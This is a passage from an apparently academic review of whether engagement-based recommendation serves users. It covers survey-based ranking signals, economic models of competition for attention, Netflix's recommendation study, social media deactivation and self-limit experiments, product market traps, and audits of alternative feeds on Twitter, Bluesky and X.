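Other systems use survey answers as the trusted signal. The Chinese video app Kuaishou asks some viewers whether they are satisfied with the video they are watching. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, report that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that under 2% of those who see it respond, or less than one answer per 10,000 views. They train a separate part of the ranking model on these answers so that the far more plentiful data on behaviour doesn't outweigh them. The question appears only after seven seconds or half the video, so the answers provide little information about videos that people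 skip at once.

Survey answers also show how poorly behaviour can reveal what people want. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), users agreed only 48.3% of the time when the company's earlier rules classed a video as matching their interests. A model trained on survey answers raised this to 63.2%. After Meta added the model to its ranking system, users saw more niche videos and fewer generic popular ones, the change Besbes and colleagues would recommend.

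Total engagement at Meta rose by 5.2% in the trial, and watch time at Kuaishou rose by about 0.5%, so better measurement doesn't have to reduce engagement. But these published successes may not be typical, because companies have little reason to adopt or publicise a signal that lowers engagement.

The choice of survey question can also reintroduce the provider's own goals. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared three questions on a large social media platform, with about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. One asked whether a video was worth the user's time, one whether it matched their interests, and one how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. The answers about returning shared little information with clicks, likes and other engagement signals. They also raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78%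 to 83%, while answers to the other two questions made no significant difference.

Bakhshi and colleagues therefore built their ranking signal on the question about returning. In a trial, it slightly increased sessions per user and reduced "not interested" responses by 2.6%, so users seem to have had fewer bad experiences. But the researchers preferred this question because it predicts return visits, which the platform wants for its own reasons. Users' answers about whether a video was worth their time barely predicted whether they came back. Someone who struggles to stay off the app could also truthfully answer that they are very likely to return.

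## The case that exit, competition and loyalty protect users

People who find an app useless can delete it. Most users of a large platform have opened it hundreds of times, have a fair idea of what they get from it, and still come back. Economists usually take repeated choices like this as good evidence of what people value. This revealed-preference defence of engagement does not assume that every click is wise. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, even users with an impulsive self stay away if they expect a bad visit.

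A provider that wants its users back next year also has a reason to leave them with some gain. The rational phone buyer returns even when they expect to gain nothing, because they know the odds and have nowhere better to go. Real users judge an app from their own visits, and may decide that it wastes their time after several long waits in a row.

Competition also gives a provider a reason to benefit its users, since a user who gains nothing will leave for a rival that offers slightly more. Evans (2013), in *Attention Rivalry Among Online Platforms*, argues that rivals compete across different types of product and keep launching new ones. On this view, a video app can lose its users to a game as easily as to another video app.

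### Learning little by little

Hébert and Zhong's model supports the defence in one case described earlier, whichever measure of engagement the provider earns from. In that case, there are only two states, beliefs can only move continuously, and the phone buyer keeps the full surplus of 0.24.

A provider that can only move beliefs gradually must take the buyer's belief through 73% to reach 92%, and the buyer leaves at 73% because that is their own stopping point. Under dilution, the buyer's belief jumps past 73%, so they never hold a belief at which they would want to leave. The freedom to stop therefore protects users only if, at some point along the way, they know enough to use it.

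The provider also has no reason to stop short of 73%, because it earns more the further the buyer's beliefs move. It therefore takes the buyer as far as they will go, which is where they wanted to end up.

With more than two states, this protection can fail. Hébert and Zhong point out that the provider still can't push the user past their stopping point on the question they care about, but can move their beliefs in other directions. Suppose the provider can also teach the buyer about the two pairs of headphones, which makes four states. It could promise good phone advice and begin with 0.12 units of gradual information about headphones. The buyer's surplus is then zero again, and their beliefs never jump.

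The result also depends on the provider earning from what users learn. A provider that earned only from the time users spent could fill the same 0.12 units without teaching them anything.

Much online content doesn't inform people gradually. Knoepfle (2024), in *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, cites tutorials and recipes. Visitors know from the title what they will learn, but often can't tell how long it will take, because the useful part is among redundant paragraphs or at an unknown point in a video.

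### Providers that know some of the same things

Knoepfle mainly studies how several providers compete for one user. Each holds one piece of information and wants as many visits as possible. In every round, each provider announces what it would reveal to a visitor and with what probability. The user sees all the offers and either visits one provider, at a cost of *c*, or stops and decides. Providers can't make promises about later rounds.

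A single provider takes the whole surplus, as in the earlier models. Knoepfle proves that with several providers there can be an equilibrium in which the user learns everything the providers know and keeps part of the surplus. No other equilibrium is better for the user.

The proof requires the providers' information to be substitutes. This means that, at any point before a provider has revealed anything, its information must be worth at least as much to the user as they expect it to be worth after hearing everything from everyone else:

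value of *i*'s information now ≥ E[value of *i*'s information after all the others]

Two reviews of the same phone will usually satisfy this, because the second adds less for someone who has read the first.

In this equilibrium, providers make all-or-nothing offers. A visit to provider *i* reveals everything it knows with probability λᵢ and otherwise reveals nothing, where

λᵢ = *c* / E[value of *i*'s information after all the others]

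The denominator is the residual value of the provider's information, meaning what it adds once the user knows the other providers' information. The user makes 1/λᵢ visits on average, so the total cost of those visits equals the residual value. A provider that required more visits would lose the user, who would do better to learn only from the others. It need not accept fewer, because once its rivals have revealed everything, it is the only source of what remains.

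For example, suppose a user wants to estimate how long a phone's battery lasts, and their loss is the square of their error. Knoepfle uses a standard statistical setting in which the expected loss is 1 divided by the total precision of the user's information. The user starts with a precision of 1, and the reviews together add 4, which cuts the expected loss from 1 to 0.2. The table shows how the user's surplus depends on who holds those reviews.

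| Who holds the information | Total cost of attention | User surplus |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer with 4 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Two reviewers with 3 and 1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Two reviewers with 2 each | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Four reviewers with 1 each | 0.20 | 0.60 |

When two reviewers have 2 units of information each, either one alone would reduce the loss to 0.33, so the other reduces it by only a further 0.13. If a visit costs 0.01, each reviewer offers a 7.5% chance per visit of revealing everything it knows and gets about 13 visits on average. A single reviewer with all the information would get 80.

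Knoepfle shows that merging two providers always makes the user worse off in this equilibrium, and that an even split is best in the battery example. If every new reviewer brings fresh evidence, each one makes the user better off. With 100 reviewers who each add a precision of 1, the surplus is 0.98 out of a possible 1, and in the limit the user learns the truth immediately. Users can even prefer reviewers whose information overlaps, if the overlap means the reviewers know less in total, because each can then demand less attention.

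Competition can also fail completely when pieces of information are useful only together. In one of Knoepfle's examples, the user has to guess whether two coins match, and each of two providers knows how a different coin landed. Knowing only one coin doesn't help the user. Once the first provider reveals its coin, the second can demand attention worth the full value of the answer. A user who foresees this won't spend any time on the first coin, so they learn nothing.

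The favourable result also depends on users seeing every offer and its true odds before they choose. Even then, Knoepfle proves only that the good equilibrium exists, and a real market might settle on a worse one.

### What competing sources choose to produce

Knoepfle's providers already have their information, whereas the news sources in Galperti and Trevino's *Coordination Motives and Competition for Attention in Information Markets* (2020) must first decide what to produce. Anyone can enter the market. Each source chooses how accurate its reports are and how clearly it writes them, and it earns only from attention. Readers want to know the facts and may also want to know what other people believe, as protesters do when they decide whether to join a rally.

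Competition almost always leaves readers with many sources that all offer the same combination of accuracy and clarity, even if readers would have paid attention to several combinations. Each new source leaves less attention for the others, until only the most profitable kind can cover its costs.

The kind of source that survives competition need not be the clearest. Clear reports have an advantage when people want to act alike, because readers tend to interpret them in the same way. When people care less about acting alike, sources full of jargon can take over the whole market if they are cheap enough to produce relative to the information they contain.

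Galperti and Trevino then ask whether a different mix of sources could make readers better off without making any source worse off. No such mix exists if the clearest kind of source wins and readers' own use of information is efficient. If another kind wins, such a mix can exist when a much clearer kind is feasible and the first moments of attention take readers little effort. Switching to clearer sources would then save readers time, and the sources would still cover their costs.

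Ordinary price competition would prevent this waste of readers' time, but here readers give sources attention instead of money. A reader can't reward a source for saving them ten minutes, because their attention during those ten minutes would have been the reward.

### What recommendations add at Netflix

Netflix is a favourable case for this argument because its users pay a subscription and can cancel it. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimate how much Netflix's recommendations add to viewing. All but one of them work for Netflix, and the other was a paid contractor. They used data on about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025, with roughly 7,000 titles on offer.

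In Zielnicki and colleagues' model, each user picks one title a day or watches nothing. A title's appeal depends on how well it fits the user's viewing history, plus a bonus if Netflix recommends it. The bonus is hard to estimate because Netflix recommends titles to people who already seem likely to watch them. But the system also varies its recommendations partly at random to learn, so the researchers compared users who looked the same to the system but were shown different titles.

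They checked the model against a five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed some categories of title more often and others less. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead correlated at 0.86 with what they watched.

Zielnicki and colleagues then used the model to simulate other ways of choosing recommendations. Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day.

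| Recommendations | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| A simple personalised method like the one Netflix used ten years earlier | −4% | +37.5% |

Users would therefore still do most of their viewing if the recommendations were random. The current system also spreads viewing across more titles than either the popular list or the older method. The true losses may be larger than those in the table, because the simulation assumes that users would trust poor recommendations as much as the current ones.

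The study also compares the chance that someone watches a title Netflix has recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. About 51% of the difference is because Netflix picks people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% is because those people respond more strongly than average to the recommendation, and only 7% comes from the effect a recommendation has on an average user. Moderately popular titles benefit most from this targeting. Very niche titles benefit less, perhaps because the right audience for them is hard to find.

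These figures suggest that the system finds titles that suit people, as the defence would predict, but they don't show how much better off users are. Zielnicki and colleagues say that higher retention should reflect greater welfare, but they decline to make precise claims because their model doesn't identify why recommendations work. Users may learn from a recommendation that a title exists or that they would probably like it, and the bonus combines these effects.

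The expected utility formula in the previous section, which could turn engagement into a measure of welfare, shows the difficulty. If users watched something on half of all days, a 16% fall would take engagement from 50% to 42% and expected utility from 0.69 to 0.54. But this calculation treats the whole bonus as something the user enjoys. The gain is real if a recommendation leads someone to a film they love, but the viewing data would look the same if it only put a film in front of them at a weak moment, when they might have been better off going to bed.

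### The cost of going elsewhere

A user who knows that better providers exist still has to find them. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where a personal AI agent collects recommendations from many platforms and picks one for the user. Platforms can exaggerate how well an item fits the request, and the agent learns the truth only about items the user consumes. If the agent ignores each platform's track record, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims a perfect match and the agent can do no better than choose at random.

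An agent that keeps track of past exaggeration does better, but must test each platform separately. Suppose a user's current platform is worth 0.5 per choice. Of 19 new platforms, one is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, and all 20 claim to be perfect. Over the first ten choices, the user averages at most 0.15 per choice, compared with 0.5 from staying put. The number of choices needed to guarantee a benefit grows in proportion to the number of platforms. The need to test therefore works like a fee for switching, even though every platform is free to try.

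In Zheng and colleagues' simulations on artificial data, users of such an agent ended up better off than those who stayed with their original platform. In a simulated market based on Amazon data, the agent's users were still worse off on average when the test ended.

Leaving a social network is also hard because the user's friends may stay. *Platform Competition with User-Generated Content* (2025) models users who differ in how much they care about a network's size. Those who care most tend to choose the larger platform, while those who care less tend to choose the one with better content, so a large network can keep many of its users when a better one appears. Friends' posts also have few substitutes. If they appear on only one network, no rival can reveal them, and by the logic of Knoepfle's model, that network can demand attention worth nearly the posts' full value. Revealed preference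 then shows only that people prefer using the network to being left out.

Finally, rivals may all pursue the same metric. In Ichihashi and Kim's model (*Addictive Platforms*, 2022), each platform chooses how addictive to make its service. A more addictive service is worth less to users overall but makes each extra minute more attractive once they have joined. Users understand this and can refuse to join. Competition makes platforms less addictive because a user can drop one and keep the others, but also more addictive because each tries to take time from its rivals.

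The balance depends on whether users have time to spare. Suppose that *a* units of time on a service with addictiveness *d* add 1 − exp(−(*a* − *d*)) to a user's welfare, and that spending a total of *T* units across all services subtracts 0.05*T*². The table shows the resulting welfare.

| Time available | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 unit | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.47 |

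With no limit on the user's time, a lone platform makes its service so addictive that the user is barely willing to join. A second platform gives the user an alternative, so both have to offer more. When the user has only 1 unit of time, a lone platform already gets all of it and gains nothing from being addictive. The model assumes that it then does what is best for the user. Two platforms would compete for that unit, leaving the user worse off than with one.

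Ichihashi and Kim find that this contest can hurt the platforms too. If making a service more addictive costs money, platforms may all spend so much on it that each would earn more if they could agree to cut back.

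## Evidence on whether users gain from their time

Economists have paid people to leave social media for a few weeks and compared them with people who stayed. They measure how much money people want in exchange for leaving, and how those who leave feel afterwards. Some have also offered people ways to limit their own use. The four accounts predict different results from these experiments.

| Account | Payment wanted for leaving | Well-being after leaving | Demand for limits |
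|---|---|---|---|
| The provider exploits its control over rational users | Almost nothing | About the same | None |
| Users act against their own wishes | Some, even from users who would be better off away | Better for users who misjudge their visits | Strong among users who know they overuse |
| Engagement measures value badly | Some, but less than a better feed would be worth | Worse | None |
| Exit and competition protect users | A lot | Worse | None |

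These predictions are for typical users. A provider that can't tell patient users from impatient ones leaves the patient ones with some gain, so even some rational users would want money to leave. The predictions about well-being also assume that surveys measure the gains and losses in the models, which is doubtful when users gain by making better decisions.

### What people want in return for leaving

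Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, studied people who deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They first asked users how much money they would want to do this. The median answer among 2,743 users was $100, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2026) in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed US college students about TikTok and Instagram in 2023 for *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025). Users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok for four weeks and $47 to leave Instagram. Only 8% of TikTok users and 14% of Instagram users would have left without payment.

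The students had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers said they might later draw a price at random and offer it to anyone whose answer suggested they would accept. If a month of TikTok is worth $50 to a student, claiming to need $80 could mean missing an offer of $60, and claiming to need $30 could mean giving up TikTok for $40.

A user who gained nothing from TikTok would leave it for a dollar, so these answers are evidence against the claim in Hébert and Zhong's model that users gain exactly nothing. The answers are consistent with the view that people come back because they get something worthwhile.

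How much people say a platform is worth to them depends heavily on the question. Sunstein asked one random group of Americans what they would pay per month to use a platform, and another what they would want for giving it up. Among Facebook users, the medians were $5 and $99. The gap was also large for the other eight platforms in the survey. In many experiments, people want about twice as much for giving up something they own as they would pay to get it, but for Facebook the ratio was about 20.

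Sunstein suspects that many of the low answers are protests against paying for something that has always been free. Some users may also give low answers because they think they are wasting their time on the platform. People who name a price for giving something up may not consider what else the money could buy, which would inflate the high answers. Deactivation experiments measure only the payment people want for leaving, so their figures probably lie towards the top of the plausible range.

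### How people feel afterwards

People who left Facebook in 2018 reported an improvement in well-being of 0.09 standard deviations, according to the policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026). A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically differ from the average. This improvement is roughly 25 to 40% of what psychological treatments such as individual therapy achieve.

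Allcott and colleagues found that people who left Facebook for an experiment spent more time with friends and family, and more time watching television alone. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and put a lower value on it. Some had apparently overestimated what it was worth to them.

People who had spent a month off Facebook still wanted a substantial payment to stay off for another, even though leaving had improved their mood. Sunstein suggests that they may not have noticed the improvement, or may have stuck close to the amount they had asked for earlier. He also suggests they may have valued things that questions about mood don't capture, such as news and contact with friends. If so, Facebook could make people slightly sadder and still be worth it to them.

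*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, run before the 2020 presidential election. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay away for only the first week. The comparison measures the effect of staying away for five more weeks. Meta's researchers took part, but the company could not block publication.

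Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. The Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance after they corrected for testing multiple outcomes. On average, the improvements were roughly equivalent to 4 in 100 people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

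The benefit of leaving Instagram was largest among women aged 18 to 24, at 0.111 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 more than younger users. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the averages because the researchers had not planned them in advance. Allcott and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week. The smallest estimate was an improvement of 0.02 standard deviations, in a sample of 151 people.

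On average, leaving these platforms made people feel slightly better. If they had been using them because they enjoyed them more than the alternatives, leaving should have made them feel worse. But the improvement is small enough to also be close to the rational model's prediction of no change.

Phone records help explain why the effects are so small. People who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram replaced all of their Instagram time with other apps. This fits Evans's argument that different kinds of platform compete for the same attention, and it means the experiment mostly compared using one app with using others.

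Mood is also only one standard of welfare. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report in *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* that people in the same experiment who left either platform took less part in politics, mainly online. Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on an overall index of knowledge, but further analysis suggests that people who left it knew less general news and may also have believed less misinformation. Someone who uses Facebook to follow the news could be happier without it but less prepared to vote.

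Both experiments left out the people who said they valued the platform most. The researchers included only the 61% of users who asked for less than $102 to leave in 2018, and only people willing to leave for $25 a week in 2020. Fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited in 2020 completed the experiment.

### Limits people set for themselves

The best evidence that people act against their own wishes comes from offering them a way to stop. In 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones for *Digital Addiction* (2021). An app recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

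The researchers let a random group set daily limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and most users could not override a limit immediately. Nobody received money for setting limits, but 78% of the group set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. The group's use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for another three weeks.

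Rational phone buyers would pay nothing for such a limit on their use, because they never regret continuing. People who enjoy all the time they spend on a good feed wouldn't pay for one either.

The researchers also paid a separate random group $2.50 for each hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. This reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. The group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than other participants in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the following three weeks, because using the apps less had weakened the habit. Participants had predicted this lasting effect fairly accurately. A weaker habit would have made the money easier to earn, but they hardly cut back before the payments began.

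When the researchers gave participants a choice between this bonus and a fixed payment, 24% said they valued the bonus more because it would give them a reason to cut back. People without the bonus or the limits underestimated their future use by only about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. The small size of this error matters because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users who can predict their visits stay away if the visits would leave them worse off overall.

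Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of the time participants spent on the six apps, or 48 minutes a day. They inferred this from the 22 minutes that people cut when they could set limits, assuming that the limits removed the whole problem. They then used a model of habit to estimate how far use would eventually fall, since using an app less today makes it less tempting tomorrow.

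The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast habits fade and how strongly people respond to incentives. Most of the alternatives the researchers tried give a larger figure. The researchers also helped participants set limits that matched their own goals, and they expect people would have cut back less without this help.

Individual effects also vary widely around the average. Self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

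In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues estimate that this overuse costs the average person $4.62 over three weeks. The extra 48 minutes a day add up to about 17 hours, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. By this estimate, the overuse takes a lot of time but reduces welfare only slightly, because most of the extra viewing is almost worth the time it takes.

The loss across all American users is about $20 billion a year. The brief compares this with estimates that users gain between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year from individual platforms. People can therefore use a platform more than they want to and still benefit from it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a user with the same share of unwanted viewing would gain a little over half as much as they would with no impulsive self.

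Cutting back improved well-being about as much as leaving a platform, as the table shows. The experiments used different well-being indexes, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Experiment | Change in use | Improvement in well-being (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | Left for four weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | Left for five extra weeks | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | Left for five extra weeks | 0.041 |
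| Payments for cutting back, 2020 | 56 minutes a day less | 0.09 |
| Limits, 2020 | 24 minutes a day less | 0.04 (not statistically significant) |

When people were paid to cut back, most of the improvement came from better concentration and less distraction. Changes in happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety were not statistically significant.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

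The estimates of what users gain from a platform are based on the payment they want for leaving it while others stay. Someone who leaves alone may miss out on what their friends are doing, which would not happen if nobody used the platform. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore also asked students about everyone leaving together.

The researchers described a plan for participating students at the university to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The plan would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students there. The table gives average answers from current users.

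| Who leaves | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The user, after researchers have asked the other participants to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

Among TikTok users, 60% would pay something for everyone to leave the platform, and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist.

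The trap appears when two measures of what a user gains from a platform are compared. The usual measure compares using the platform with being left out while others use it, and gives the average TikTok user a gain of $55. The other compares using TikTok with a world in which nobody uses it, and gives a loss of $24. Being left out is therefore $79 worse for the average user than having no TikTok at all. For Instagram, the difference is $53.

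Users can fall into this trap even if they are fully rational and have no trouble stopping, because each is right to come back as long as everyone else does. So the usual defence of engagement, that people wouldn't keep coming back to something that harmed them, fails for these users.

This kind of trap also strengthens the provider's position. In the rational models, the provider can take users' time until they are no better off than if they left, so it can take more if leaving becomes more unpleasant. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that this gives companies a reason to make leaving more unpleasant. Their example is Apple's green message bubbles, which make it obvious when someone doesn't have an iPhone.

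The researchers asked the same questions about navigation apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies. Students would still want money if everyone had to give these apps up, so a general dislike of technology is an unlikely explanation. This doesn't rule out annoyance at friends who are always on their phones, since few people use navigation apps for hours while with friends.

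In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) found that among people who don't use the platforms, 83% would pay to remove TikTok from their campus and 56% would pay to remove Instagram. Among users who wanted a platform gone, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok said fear of missing out was their main reason for staying.

The evidence for TikTok is less consistent than these figures suggest. When the researchers asked users directly whether they would prefer a world without the platform, 57% of Instagram users said yes, but only 33% of TikTok users did, even though TikTok users had offered more money on average to get rid of their platform than Instagram users had.

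The sample also limits what the results can show, because all the participants were college students and only about half of those who began the surveys agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students in the Instagram survey gave the campus-wide plan, on average, a 45% chance of going ahead. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less, so other students' doubts probably made the trap look smaller than it is.

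### The platform and its ranking

These experiments all measure the effect of a whole platform. Facebook includes friends' posts, groups and event invitations as well as a ranking formula, so people might gain from the platform overall and still lose from the way it ranks posts. A platform might also do harm for reasons unrelated to ranking. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook's arrival at US colleges in 2004 and 2005, before it had a news feed, worsened students' mental health.

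If the apps people switch to also rank by engagement, the experiments will not measure any harm those apps share with the one people left. The small effect of leaving Instagram shows only that Instagram was slightly worse for people's mood than whatever replaced it, which was mostly other apps.

The experiments are also ageing. Even the most recent papers use data from 2020 and 2023, and Allcott and colleagues note that short videos have become much more popular since their experiment.

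Deactivation payments don't exactly measure surplus in the rational model, where the user gains nothing compared with making the same decision without the provider's information. A phone buyer who leaves a video app for a month still remembers the reviews they have watched, and can look for advice elsewhere or delay buying until they return. They might therefore accept very little money to leave, even if the app's advice had been valuable. They might also want $50 because their friends post there, even if the time spent waiting for the phone advice had cancelled out its value.

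A more direct test would randomly withhold a provider's information from some people who have a decision to make. Researchers could then compare the two groups on the quality of their decisions and the time they spent. The 2020 election experiment comes closest to this because it measured what people knew as well as how they felt, but it did not measure how much that knowledge was worth to them.

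## Evidence from feeds ranked for other goals

Deactivation experiments can't isolate the effect of the ranking formula, so researchers keep people on a platform and change only which posts they see, or in what order. They judge the result by asking people what they think of the posts, how they feel, or which feed they would rather have. They can't judge it by engagement, because a feed built to maximise engagement should win on that measure whether or not it helps anyone.

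Position alone affects what people click. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's popular feed and asked them to pick up to three of ten posts to read. Different people saw the same ten posts in different positions. The odds of someone picking a post were about 40% lower when it was in the bottom half than when it was at the top. Position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people thought a post was, and few gave position as a reason for their choice. Some of a post's clicks therefore reflect where the platform put it, and a platform that learns from clicks learns partly from its own earlier ranking. Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025) model this kind of feedback loop in *Ranking for Engagement*.

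### Which tweets users wanted

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether engagement-based ranking gives people what they want. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, shortly before the platform became X. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed, as a chronological timeline would have shown them.

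Users then answered questions about each tweet, with the two sets mixed in random order. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The standard of welfare here is stated preference, which doesn't depend on clicks.

Overall, users rated the engagement-based tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, a very small difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, a standard deviation can't be more than 1, so the gain is at most equivalent to moving 6 tweets in every 100 from "indifferent" to "yes". Experiments inside Twitter had already found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline, so it held their attention better without showing them many more tweets they wanted.

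Users preferred the chronological selection of political tweets. The table gives the difference between the timelines in standard deviations, and a positive number means the engagement-based timeline scored higher.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

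The small overall gain therefore came from non-political tweets, because the algorithm either chose better ones or showed more of them. Users felt slightly happier with the engagement-based timeline, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Its political tweets contained more hostility between the two sides, and reading them made users feel worse about their political opponents.

People might reply to an infuriating tweet on impulse and regret it, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-selves model. They might also be glad they replied but not want more tweets like it. In either case, the platform would wrongly take the reply as a sign that they want more. The audit can't show which explanation is right.

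Milli and colleagues also built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest out of about twenty. Because the researchers selected these tweets by stated preference, the timeline was bound to score well on that measure. Its tweets were also less angry and less partisan than those in the engagement-based timeline, and they made readers happier. But the timeline was less partisan mainly because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side and about as much towards their opponents.

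In Saeedi and colleagues' model, a provider confirms users' beliefs because this keeps them waiting. The users in the audit asked for much the same thing even when nobody was trying to hold their attention. Ranking by stated preference can therefore make people more satisfied while showing them less from those they disagree with. When the researchers gave priority to tweets without hostility among those with the same rating, this greatly reduced hostile content without showing users more from their own side.

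Engagement-based ranking had already chosen half of the pool of about twenty tweets, which limits these results. Users might welcome civil tweets from their opponents if the pool contained any. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users overall, and people don't normally rate every tweet they read.

### Feeds built from what people ask for

Other researchers have asked people to design a feed instead of rating single posts. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, began with a survey of Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news and science posts and react to them. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they would want in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones,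 but had not engaged with reliable sources more.

The researchers counted a gap when someone engaged with low-quality news but gave that kind of content one coin or none. Of the 38 people who passed the screening questions, 34 showed a gap. But the test made a gap likely, because the researchers told participants to scroll instinctively and a timer was running.

In interviews, twenty of the participants who showed a gap built a news feed for an imaginary person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. They chose from 15 real Facebook posts, then compared their feed with the same posts ranked by their original engagement. Their feeds resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more reliable sources near the top. Unlike the timelines that Twitter users' ratings produced, the participants' feeds mixed political views about as much as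 the engagement ranking did.

Participants considered the feeds they made more satisfying and higher in quality than those ranked for engagement. But they had just made these feeds, after a conversation about the values a feed should serve. Kim and colleagues had them design for imaginary people to reduce the pressure to present themselves well, which also meant that nobody had to use the feed they made. The engagement ranking was also a weak comparison, because it was the same for everyone, while real platforms tailor theirs to each user. The study is better evidence of what young adults think a news feed should contain than of what would make them better off.

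People also find it hard to say what they want from a feed. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI interviewer could help, using Bluesky, a social network that lets anyone create a feed. All 400 participants first typed a description of a feed they would like. Half then answered the interviewer's questions about what the feed was for, which topics it should cover and what kinds of post to avoid. The other half wrote a second description using written advice on the same points. A language model turned each description into a feed of real Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two feeds side by side without knowing which was which.

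Among people who did an interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their typed description and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the feed from the interview, compared with 50% in their first feed. In the group with written advice, 33% preferred the second feed and 28% the first, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The figures of 48% and 29% compare two ways of asking people what they want. Neither feed used engagement, so the figures can't be used to compare user-designed feeds with engagement-based ranking. If half an hour's thought and some good questions can change people's answers, a platform that ranks by a quick survey may be relying on preferences its users haven't fully worked out.

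Participants who had done the interview also gave lower ratings to the posts in their first feed than the other group gave to theirs, although both groups had produced those feeds in the same way. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview questions made people think harder about what they wanted. This is a problem for any study that measures satisfaction, because the same feed can score worse if its users have thought more about what they want.

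In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let X users rank posts by the values the posts express. The values came from a psychological theory that lists 19, including caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A language model estimated how strongly each post expressed each value. The system multiplied each estimate by the user's weight for that value and added up the results, much as X's formula does with predicted likes and replies.

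In a first experiment, 141 users filled in a questionnaire about their values, and the researchers ranked their feeds by one value at a time. When users saw the new feed beside X's own ranking, they picked it out in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In July 2025, another 250 users used sliders to set their own weights for the values. They recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% if they had moved more.

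The new rankings were almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06. This means that the two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order only about 53% of the time. X's ranking favoured posts about pleasure and novelty, while users' settings gave the largest boost to posts about other people's welfare.

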